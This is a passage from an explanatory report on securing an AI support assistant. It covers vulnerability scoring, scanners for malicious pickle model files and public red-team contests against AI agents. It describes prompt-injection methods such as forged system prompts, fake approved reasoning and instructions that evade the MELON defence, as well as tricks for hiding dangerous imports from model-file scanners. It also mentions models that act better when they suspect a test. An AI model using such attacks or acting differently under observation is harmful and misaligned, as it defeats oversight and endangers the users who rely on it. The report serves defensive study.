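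This formula doesn't include whether attackers use the flaw or whether the retailer uses the code. Say the gateway flaw scores 8.2, because it exposes all the data that passes through the gateway but lets an attacker change only a little. Ranking by severity alone would then put textserve ahead of the open gateway, although textserve's flaw can't hurt the retailer.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates it daily from data such as published exploit code and observed attacks. A flaw can have a high severity score and a low EPSS score. CVE-2025-32434, a PyTorch flaw from April 2025, has a severity of 9.3, yet Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* gives an EPSS score of 0.00225, or about one chance in 440. A low score is reassuring about mass attacks across the internet,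 but less so about a flaw like this one. The attacker needs a victim to load a file, which leaves fewer traces for the model to learn from.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have already used. A listing is a strong reason to fix a flaw at once. Absence is much weaker evidence that a flaw can wait, because flaws are added only after somebody has been attacked, and one in a little-known gateway package might never be listed. David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software security company Contrast Security, told The Hacker News (2026) that defenders should concentrate their limited resources on KEV and on measures of exploitability. That is sensible advice for a company with thousands of findings, but a retailer with only two can look at both.

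CISA also adds brief judgements to many CVE records. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) shows that, for the January 2026 PyTorch flaw, CISA recorded no known exploitation, no easy way to automate an attack, and total technical impact. These separate judgements let the retailer see why a flaw ranks where it does, which a single score would not show.

### Whether the code can run

Unlike the three scores, reachability analysis examines the retailer's own system. The tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and looks for a path from the application to the flawed function. If there is no path, the finding can be given lower priority. *CAPE* (2026) applied this to 6,138 findings in 30 projects and classified 43.3% of them as unreachable. The share was 53.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, which install many build tools that never run in the finished product, and 27.4%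 in Python projects.

The tool needs a record of which function is flawed, and most advisories don't include one in a form a program can read. The exception is the vulnerability database for the Go programming language. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) used that database to test 12 popular Go projects and cut the number of reported flaws from 121 to 31. Most AI software is written in Python, for which somebody would have to identify the flawed functions first.

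Python also makes the call graph less reliable. Programs often pass functions as values or look them up by name while running, so a tool that only reads the code can miss a call. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) therefore checked "not reachable" verdicts by running the programs, since a verdict is wrong if the flawed function runs. Such errors are harmful because they can lead people to stop looking.

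Errors also occur in the other direction, because a path on the map may depend on conditions that never hold, as *VEX-Bench* (2026) points out. *SCARVA* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a compression library inside the database program MongoDB. MongoDB's code can reach the flaw, but its default configuration never selects Brotli. Similarly, in the textserve finding, a call graph would probably show a path from the assistant's requests to the video decoder, and only the choice of a text-only model keeps anything from reaching the decoder.

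### Upgrading, isolating or accepting

The retailer should upgrade the gateway to 1.5 and check that the assistant still works. It should also scan again after the upgrade, because the new release may add dependencies.

Upgrading the inference library is harder. These libraries change fast, and the vLLM flaw alone affected 18 releases, from 0.8.3 to 0.14.0. A new release may require a different version of PyTorch, which may need different GPU libraries, so one upgrade can require several others. The new release may also change how the library formats a conversation for the model, so the retailer should rerun its saved red-team attacks after such an upgrade, as it would after changing the model.

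If an upgrade has to wait, the retailer can isolate the component, as Microsoft did with FFmpeg, to limit what an attacker could reach. The retailer could switch off the video endpoint, or run the inference library in a container that can't open connections to the internet.

The retailer could also accept the textserve finding for now, with a reason such as "This server runs a text-only model and never decodes video. Review before changing the model." The second sentence matters because switching to a model that accepts video would make the flaw dangerous without changing any package. Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format for recording such decisions so that scanners can stop repeating the finding. The retailer would still have to connect the entry to its model settings, since a scanner that ignores findings on a VEX list won't detect when the reason no longer applies.

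### Libraries inside other packages

The scan found nothing wrong with photofix because it searched only for the package's name, and the flaw is in an image decoder that the maintainers compiled and copied into the package. Many Python packages include compiled libraries this way so that they will install on any Linux machine, but their metadata lists only Python dependencies. Updating the operating system's copy of the decoder doesn't help, because photofix uses its own. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025), a standard for Python packages, gives the example of the imaging package Pillow, which contained 16 such libraries. Two common tools, Syft and Grype, detected none of them.

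Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages bundle outside libraries directly, but those packages affect 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies.

Looking inside the package creates the opposite problem, false positives. Linux distributions often backport fixes, which means they repair an old release of a library instead of moving to a new one. Debian 9, for example, kept OpenSSL at version 1.1.0l but had added fixes for 25 CVEs by the eleventh revision of its package. A scanner that reads only "1.1.0l" would report flaws that Debian had already removed. A call graph doesn't show whether a flaw has been fixed, because the application reaches the same function in the repaired copy as in the flawed one.

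Alexopoulos and colleagues identify the exact copy of a bundled library from its machine code, which packaging tools leave unchanged when they alter the library's labels. Their program computes a fingerprint of the code and looks it up in a collection of past operating-system packages. If it finds no match, it assumes that somebody built the library from its original source code, and calls a function inside the library that returns its version. A text search isn't enough because it can't recover the version of about two-thirds of the 50 most frequently bundled libraries. FreeType, which draws fonts, stores its version as three separate numbers, and one library in ten contains no version. The method identified 94.9% of the bundled copies of libraries that had at least one CVE, while four older tools mostly raised false alarms.

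It would be simpler if whoever builds a package recorded what went into it. Larson's standard reserves a folder inside each Python package for SBOMs, in formats such as CycloneDX or SPDX. He tested it with a modified version of auditwheel, the tool that copies libraries into packages, and Syft and Grype could then read the contents. Larson reports in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that more than 300 projects on PyPI soon shipped such files, and that Fedora and Red Hat adopted the standard to reduce false alarms. Those projects are still a tiny share of PyPI. An SBOM is also only as good as the information in it, so Larson recommends that maintainers record what they don't know as well as what they do.

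Packages can bundle compiled GPU libraries in the same way. PyTorch either contains NVIDIA's CUDA libraries or installs them as separate packages, depending on the build. The GPU driver is usually installed on the host machine, outside the container, so an image scan misses it. The retailer has to add it to the inventory by hand.

### Model files that run code

Opening a model file can be as dangerous as running a program if the file was saved with pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file holds a list of instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the saved object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. Legitimate model files use these instructions to rebuild arrays of weights, but an attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command of their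 choice. The command runs while the model is loading.

A scanner reads a model file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. ModelScan flags functions on a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling flags everything that isn't on a list of safe ones. PickleScan combines the two approaches. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, uses PickleScan and shows visitors the imports in each file (Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*).

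A function's name often isn't enough to show whether a file is malicious. Python's getattr, which fetches part of an object, appears in both harmless and malicious files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Attackers can also hide the name. Pickle lets a file refer to functions by number, using a table in Python's memory. A malicious file can change the table and then use an innocent-looking number, so the dangerous function never appears in the list of imports. Other attacks pack the file so that the scanner checks one part of an archive while PyTorch loads another.

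The DITTO scanner imitates the interpreter step by step and assesses what a model file does with each function. On a test set built by its developers, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The developers had discovered some of those attacks themselves, so the scanner could well do worse against new ones.

A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three scanners on artificial files, which they grouped into 70 malicious and 65 harmless families. ModelScan was right about every family it judged, but it judged only 67 of the 135, and 48 of the rest were malicious. ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious families but also 60 of the harmless ones. Many of those harmless files used instructions that could run code, so the warnings were cautious but not unreasonable. A company that scans downloaded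 models should treat an unfinished scan as a failure, because otherwise it would admit the files that the scanner couldn't read.

### The loading mode that was meant to be safe

PyTorch's loading function offers another protection, a setting called weights_only=True that lets a pickle file use only an approved set of operations. A restricted loader like this blocks the attack without anyone having to judge whether the file is malicious, but it can also reject harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which a similar loader, PickleBall, could not open 51 of 252 harmless models.

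PyTorch's documentation described loading model files with `weights_only=True` as safe. In April 2025 the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could still run commands when loaded this way. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected, with the fix in 2.6.0. The flaw was especially bad for careful users, who had chosen the setting to open files they didn't trust.

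The same mode failed again nine months later, in January 2026, when PyTorch disclosed CVE-2026-24747, the flaw that GitHub had filed under the wrong name, and credited Zhou with finding it. The loader had not properly checked some instructions or the declared size of the data, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. The flaw affected versions up to 2.9.1, including 2.6.0, which had fixed the first flaw. A retailer that had upgraded promptly in 2025 had a clean scan for months while the second flaw was in its software.

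### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed, needs no interpreter. A file begins with a text description of its arrays, written in JSON and limited to 100 MB, followed by the raw numbers. The loader reads the description and copies or maps the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't use one to run code, and a scanner doesn't have to work out whether a file's instructions are malicious. A bug in the loader could still cause harm, but the loader does far less than a pickle interpreter, so it has fewer places for bugs.

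Safetensors is the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face's site, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). But Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found that 9.3% still contained pickle-based models, including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The retailer should use the safetensors copy of its model if there is one. Otherwise, it can convert the pickle file once, on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value.

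A model file can be unsafe even if its weights are safe. GGUF, a format for running models efficiently, also restricts a file to data, but that data includes a chat template, which sets out how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it. SGLang, another inference library, processed these templates without a sandbox, using a tool that could run Python code. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, an attacker could publish a model with a malicious template, and the code would run when a request reached SGLang's document-ranking service. The centre published the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in April 2026 after receiving no reply from the project. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. A dependency scan would catch the flaw by SGLang's version, but a check of the weights alone would miss it.

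### What the National Vulnerability Database no longer adds

This matching works only if someone has described each flaw in a form that programs can use. A new CVE may contain little more than a paragraph of text. For years, NIST's analysts aimed to "enrich" every CVE by adding a severity score and a list of affected products, but they fell behind from early 2024. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only priority flaws. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. NIST had enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

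A flaw now gets priority if it is in the KEV catalogue, affects software that the federal government uses, or affects critical software as defined by a US executive order, such as programs that run with special privileges. The database still lists other flaws but marks them as not scheduled. NIST moved its unenriched backlog from before March 2026 into the same category. Anyone can request enrichment of a flaw by email.

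A missing product list is the most serious gap for a scanner that relies on the NVD, because the scanner then has nothing to compare with the inventory. It reports no finding, so the retailer sees the same result as if its software were sound. A scanner set to show only high severity scores may also hide a flaw that it does match if the flaw has no score. The Hacker News cites the security company VulnCheck's estimate that about 10,000 flaws from 2025 still had no CVSS score.

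NIST used to score every flaw itself, even when the organisation that issued the CVE had already scored it. It no longer does this routinely, so the only score may come from the company that made the flawed product. NIST also now re-examines an altered record only when it knows the change materially affects its own data, so a correction to the list of affected versions could take longer to arrive.

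Other databases fill much of the gap for Python packages. The Python community, GitHub and GitLab each maintain one that lists affected packages by name and version, and OSV combines the first two with others. The PyTorch and vLLM flaws all appear there with exact version ranges. A scanner should query more than one database because each contains errors, as GitHub's did for "pytorch". Linux distributions publish their own advisories, which also account for backported fixes.

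Compiled libraries that were built from source and copied into another package are harder to cover. Neither a package registry nor a Linux distribution is responsible for that copy, so a scanner often has only the CVE record and whatever the NVD has added to it. This is true of the decoder inside photofix and may be true of parts of the GPU software. For these, the retailer has to follow the projects' own security notices. If its scanner allows, it should also report components the scanner has no data for separately from those with no known flaws.

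## Controlled experiments with attackers

A red team has no list of known flaws to check its results against, so researchers run experiments to learn what red teams can find. They have people or programs attack AI systems and count the successful attacks.

### Public contests against AI agents

Recent contests mostly target agents, models that use tools, such as the retailer's support assistant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest public contest. The security company Gray Swan ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on its online contest platform, the Arena. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored it along with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

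Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, without knowing which model they faced. Each scenario gave an agent simulated tools and rules to follow, and defined what counted as breaking them. In one, attackers tried to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a user when it had information that the user was 14. A program judged the attempts first, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

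Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per user session, which can include several attempts, was 12.7%. The success rate per goal was 100%, because contestants got every model to commit every type of violation. The last figure matters most to the retailer, because a dishonest customer can ignore the failures and reuse the one message that worked.

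Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as a payment the rules prohibited, the rates were 36.8% for hidden attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. Hidden attacks therefore look more dangerous, but contestants chose which scenarios to spend time on, so part of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios where each kind of attack was used.

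The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With one try per goal, the attacks achieved 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model. With ten tries, they achieved nearly all of them on most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks, and don't reflect the difficulty of inventing them, which took a crowd of people a month.

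Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too. One template, with a blank for the harmful request, achieved 58% of the attackers' goals against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% against Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model like the retailer's. Attackers also commonly forged a new system prompt, inserted fake reasoning in which the model had already approved the request, or claimed that a new session had begun with different rules.

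More capable models weren't consistently safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but wasn't correspondingly harder to break. Zou and colleagues also warn that OpenAI's o3 may look worse than it was, because it was added after the contestants had practiced for weeks. All these models are now several generations old.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026) reported on the launch in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, before there were any results. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and new scenarios came out each week until 2 November. Attackers hid instructions in places such as web pages and forum posts that an agent would read while doing a task. Models in the public Arena have their guardrails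 on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, some with the guardrails off, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, attackers often broke Chinese developers' open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. He says models have become much more robust since then, and that setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If success rates fall from one contest to the next, part of the reason may be fewer skilled attackers.

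### Retesting published defences

Developers of a defence usually test it by trying some known attacks and reporting how few succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests are misleading, because the attacks are older than the defence and nobody has adjusted them to get past it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

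One of the team's attack programs works by search. It keeps a pool of attack texts and gives some of them to a language model, along with the target's responses and a second model's score for each, from 1 to 10. The first model writes new versions, and the program tries those on the target, up to 800 times per scenario. Another program trains the attacking model itself, rewarding it when an attack does well.

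The table gives results on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public test set in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with the defence switched on.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks done, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
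|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | A classifier looks for injections | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | A classifier looks for injections | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

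The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a company that ran only that test would have thought the model immune. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it the agent finished only 39% of its ordinary tasks, so a retailer that installed it might fail many honest customers.

Tests of the MELON defence show how an attacker can adapt. MELON runs the model once normally and then again with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model makes the same tool calls both times, the material must contain instructions, and MELON raises an alarm. Without a description of MELON, the search program succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers gave it one, it began writing instructions that told the model to ignore them if the task was only a summary. The second run then no longer made the same tool calls, and the success rate rose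 to 95%.

Nasr's team deliberately assumed a strong attacker. The search program had access to a classifier's confidence that a text contained an injection, which somebody filing a support ticket wouldn't have. Where the search succeeded, however, it needed a modest number of tries, with the median before the first success ranging from 13 to 110 depending on the model and the defence. Nasr and colleagues caution against using their figures to rank defences, since they followed each defence's original test procedure and those procedures differ.

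The study left out defences in which the system decides which actions to take before the model reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions then arrive too late to change the plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that such defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do. The thirty-day check in the retailer's refund tool also doesn't rely on the model's judgement, so the failure of the 12 defences in the study is not evidence against it.

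### People against programs

Nasr's team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

The 100% is the combined result of a crowd, with up to several hundred people working on each scenario, whereas the program ran once. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a single person is better than the program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two broke fewer than it did. Nasr and colleagues expect that running the program several times from scratch would raise its score considerably, because its results varied so much by chance from run to run.

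Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a training site with puzzles such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

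The users chose whether to automate instead of being assigned a method, and people who can write an attack program probably know more about security to begin with. They also made far more attempts, averaging 472.5 in an automated session and 8 in a manual one. Mulla and colleagues had to guess which sessions were automated, and they labelled a session that way if either of two language models classified it as automated. One model flagged 580 sessions and the other 881. They also counted anybody who mixed the two methods as automated. Purely automated attacks solved 76.9% of puzzles and mixed ones 63.1%.

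Manual attacks were quicker when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people tend not to write programs for puzzles they can solve quickly by hand. One user got a secret in 12 tries by asking the model for the answer to a riddle without the riddle itself. A program needed 614 tries to extract a hidden database table named "concessions" from a cinema chatbot, and a person probably wouldn't have tried that many times. The final message asked about "confessions", and the chatbot refused the request but still printed the price list. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with the approach and programs try the variations. This fits their examples, though their data can't prove it is the best way to divide the work.

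Developers now train models to act as attackers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained through self-play (repeated contests between models). Such a model can test every new version of a product. But its results depend on what it learned to look for, so a low success rate for its attacks is weaker evidence that a product can resist attackers who use other methods.

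Models are also attacking ordinary software. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared AI agents working alone with teams of people who used AI in a hacking contest. On one challenge, a team that gave its AI only the original task description did no better than the agents working alone. The paper concludes that autonomous agents are only as good as their knowledge of the field. A person who adds no knowledge therefore adds little. The agents lacked administrator rights, which stopped them from using some tools, so the contest may understate what they could do. The targets were security puzzles, so the results don't carry over directly to attacks such as persuading a model to issue a refund.

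By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could rediscover 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company's earlier Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Since the flaws were already public, the models may have learned about some of them in training. A figure that an unnamed security firm gave Anthropic avoids this problem. Of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found for the firm, one in six were bugs that every other leading model the firm had tried had missed.

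A red team that wants to use such a model has to check which version it is getting. Claude Fable 5.2, the version most customers can buy, is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Companies have to apply for access to Mythos. If a tester asks Fable to write an exploit or carry out a penetration test, the safeguards block the request and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. A team that didn't notice the switch could report that its system had withstood a state-of-the-art attacker when it had only withstood Opus 4.8.

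### Success rates of recent models

AI developers publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, when they release the model. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates by number of attempts, which was rare at the time. VentureBeat reported the results for prompt injection. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but the results were very different when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on.

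| Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The model looks much safer when judged by a single attempt than by 200, and comparing the two rates shows that the chance of success varied between attacks. If every attack had the same 17.8% chance on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some attacks must have had little or no chance of working, and for those the choice of attack mattered much more than the number of tries.

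The safeguards reduced the rate over 200 attempts by about a quarter, which helps against a casual attacker but isn't enough for a company whose agent can move money.

Attack success rates fell during 2026. In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and its indirect attacks 3.77%. TechRepublic notes that these figures are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a break-in to a real product. The vendor blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. A buyer would need to know whether that 0.41% is a share of scenarios or of attempts, because if it is a share of independent attempts, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least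 once.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external prompt injection benchmark. In September it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. These results show progress in one respect, but they don't measure how often the attack a retailer fears would work.

Newer models don't improve in every way. OpenAI's safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests, taken from real use and human red-teaming, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. But jailbreak resistance got worse in testing of the later GPT-6.2 models, according to OpenAI's card for them, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI responded by changing when the models refuse high-risk requests.

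### When two success rates are comparable

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same goals, the same number of tries and the same access to the system, and the scorer made the same errors for both. These conditions differ surprisingly often. Chouldechova and colleagues compare two jailbreaks, one that succeeds 65% of the time and one that succeeds 40%, to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. The trial's comparison would be worthless, however many patients enrolled, if the researchers had counted survival after two years for one group and three years for the other.

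The table sets out how these conditions differed in the experiments above.

| Result | Share of what | Tries | Who judged | What attackers saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest by Zou and colleagues, 3.4% | Attempts | As many as contestants made | A program, with experts on appeal | Live feedback from the agent |
| Search program by Nasr and colleagues, 69% | Scenarios | Up to 800 | The test set's automatic check | The agent's output and a score |
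| Contestants of Nasr and colleagues, 100% | Scenarios | As many as the whole crowd made | Automatic check, with people on appeal | The agent's reasoning and tool calls |
| Crucible users of Mulla and colleagues, 47.6% by hand and 69.5% automated | Pairs of one user and one puzzle | As many as each user made | Whether the user found the secret | The model's replies |

Even the two rows from Nasr's team were not directly comparable at first. The contest website counted an attack as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and also finished the user's own task, while the automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's aim. The team therefore dropped the requirement to finish the user's task when scoring the human contestants.

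Allowing more tries can also make a harmless setting look dangerous. Chouldechova's team sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings that included different levels of randomness. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings. When the team took the best of 49 replies to each request, the success rate rose with the randomness. More randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none before, and with 49 tries, such requests could succeed at least once.

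A scorer's error rate can vary with the model and the type of attack. Two automatic judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Some jailbreaks add a string of nonsense characters that can make the model ramble, and a judge may mark the rambling as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a scorer's error rates separately for each model and each method of attack. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming still has no standard measure of success, and that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it.

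Testers can't easily check which model they are testing when somebody else runs the system. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model was answering them under the same name. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had come from another model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, according to SecurityWeek. The first point disputes whether the researcher had reached Fable 5, and the second disputes whether the outputs counted as a successful jailbreak. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but only it has records of which model replied, and an outside tester would need those records to settle the argument.

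Researchers often can't correct such problems afterwards unless they stored every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues reran one earlier experiment because the saved data didn't allow a fair comparison. If the retailer logs every test it runs, it can at least recalculate old success rates when it changes its definition of success.

### What carries over to a real product

Contest prizes can be a weaker incentive than real theft. The 2025 Gray Swan contest paid $171,800 for about 62,000 successes, or less than $3 each on average, while a thief who gets a $40 refund earns much more. Prizes matter more for the behavior they encourage. Gray Swan paid partly for the number of successes, which rewards repeating an attack that works. Nasr's contest paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, so people continued to attack scenarios they had already beaten. Beginners who send many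 hopeless messages lower the success rate. In one of Nasr's challenges, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter and 23.8% with one. The increase is more plausibly due to a change in who attacked the model and what they already knew, since a filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to have made the model so much easier to fool.

Contestants also got more help than most criminals would. In Nasr's contest, they could watch the agent reason and use its tools, and the website showed them immediately whether the attack had worked. Somebody who plants a ticket in the retailer's system may have to wait days for a customer to ask the right question, and even then sees nothing. Contest results therefore seem to overstate the retailer's risk, unless the attacker recreates the assistant with a downloaded copy of the same model.

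The attacker's goals in an experiment can be too easy or too hard. Several of AgentDojo's attacks try to make an agent send an email that reads "Hey, how is it going?" A model may comply because the message is harmless, but it might resist a request to send somebody's passwords. For the support assistant, though, the artificial goal is close to the real one, because issuing refunds is a normal part of its job and nothing about the action itself would warn the model.

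Deployed products have protections that many experiments leave out. The retailer can limit how often customers retry, close suspicious accounts, and have a person approve large refunds. The most active Crucible user made 37,698 attempts, and a shop with any limit on messages would have stopped that person early. Some kinds of protection matter more than others. In the Opus 4.6 tests, the added safeguards still let more than half of the attacks through after 200 tries, while the thirty-day check would block a refund on any old order.

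Experiments can also look too reassuring because models sometimes suspect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says that it makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A prompt injection does not have to look like a test, but a simulated shop with three customers and one oddly worded ticket might well. The retailer can reduce the problem by filling its safe copy with realistic orders and conversations.

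Simulated tools are also much simpler than real ones. The agents in these contests had no old video library or faulty gateway to attack, so the success rates cover only attacks that go through the model. The support assistant could do well in all of these experiments even if anyone who found the flaw in gateway 1.4 could bypass the credential check.

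## Measurements of AI software and of scanners

The attacks in those contests all went through a model. Researchers estimate how often the packages and files a model depends on contain flaws by collecting public code in bulk and comparing it with published lists of known flaws. Much of this code comes from research projects, and a count of flawed packages doesn't show whether anyone could attack them. Still, the counts give a rough idea of what a first scan of an AI system is likely to find.

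### Flawed packages in public language-model code

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined 52 language models whose developers had published their code on GitHub. They listed the 482 packages that the code imports, looked them up in the security company Snyk's database, and found 890 known flaws. Most of these, 632, were in three large packages: TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework; Django, which programmers use to build websites; and Ansible, a tool for configuring servers.

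Projects' dependency files are a better guide. Of the 33 projects with such a file, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one version with a known flaw. The paper's abstract gives 75.8% as a share of all the models, but 25 of 52 is 48%. The other projects declared no versions, so nobody can check them this way. The paper also gives two counts of projects with a file, 30 in the description of the data and 33 in the results. If 30 is right, the share rises to 83%.

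Overall, 23.2% of the declared dependencies allowed a flawed version. The average file had about 12 entries, so a typical project would have two or three findings, not counting transitive dependencies. The worst case was transformers, a library for loading and running language models, where 18 of the 22 declared versions had known flaws.

A developer can pin a dependency to one exact version or accept a range, such as 4.28 or later. Liu and colleagues found that 19.8% of exact pins and 28.5% of ranges allowed a flawed version. The comparison favors pins because the study counted a range as flawed if any version in it was. An installer normally picks the newest version a range allows, which may be sound, while a flawed pin installs the flawed version every time. The retailer's lock file works like a set of pins, so it makes installations repeatable but keeps old flaws in place until somebody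 changes it.

The sample is old for AI. The average project dates from 2021, and some developers have probably stopped maintaining their code. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether a project ever runs the flawed part of a package, and the *CAPE* study showed that many findings are unreachable. A scanner would flag all 25 projects, but an attacker might be able to break into far fewer.

### Years without a published warning

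For half of the 890 flaws, more than 56.2 months (about 4.7 years) passed between the first flawed release and public disclosure. A dependency scan would not have detected these flaws before disclosure. The sample excludes undisclosed flaws, so the real delay is probably longer.

An earlier study of 698 Python packages found a median of 39 months. Liu and colleagues suggest that outsiders examine AI packages less closely than mature Python packages. That may be true, but three packages contain 71% of the flaws, so the difference could also come from how those three projects handled their bugs. TensorFlow once fixed 117 minor flaws in a single release.

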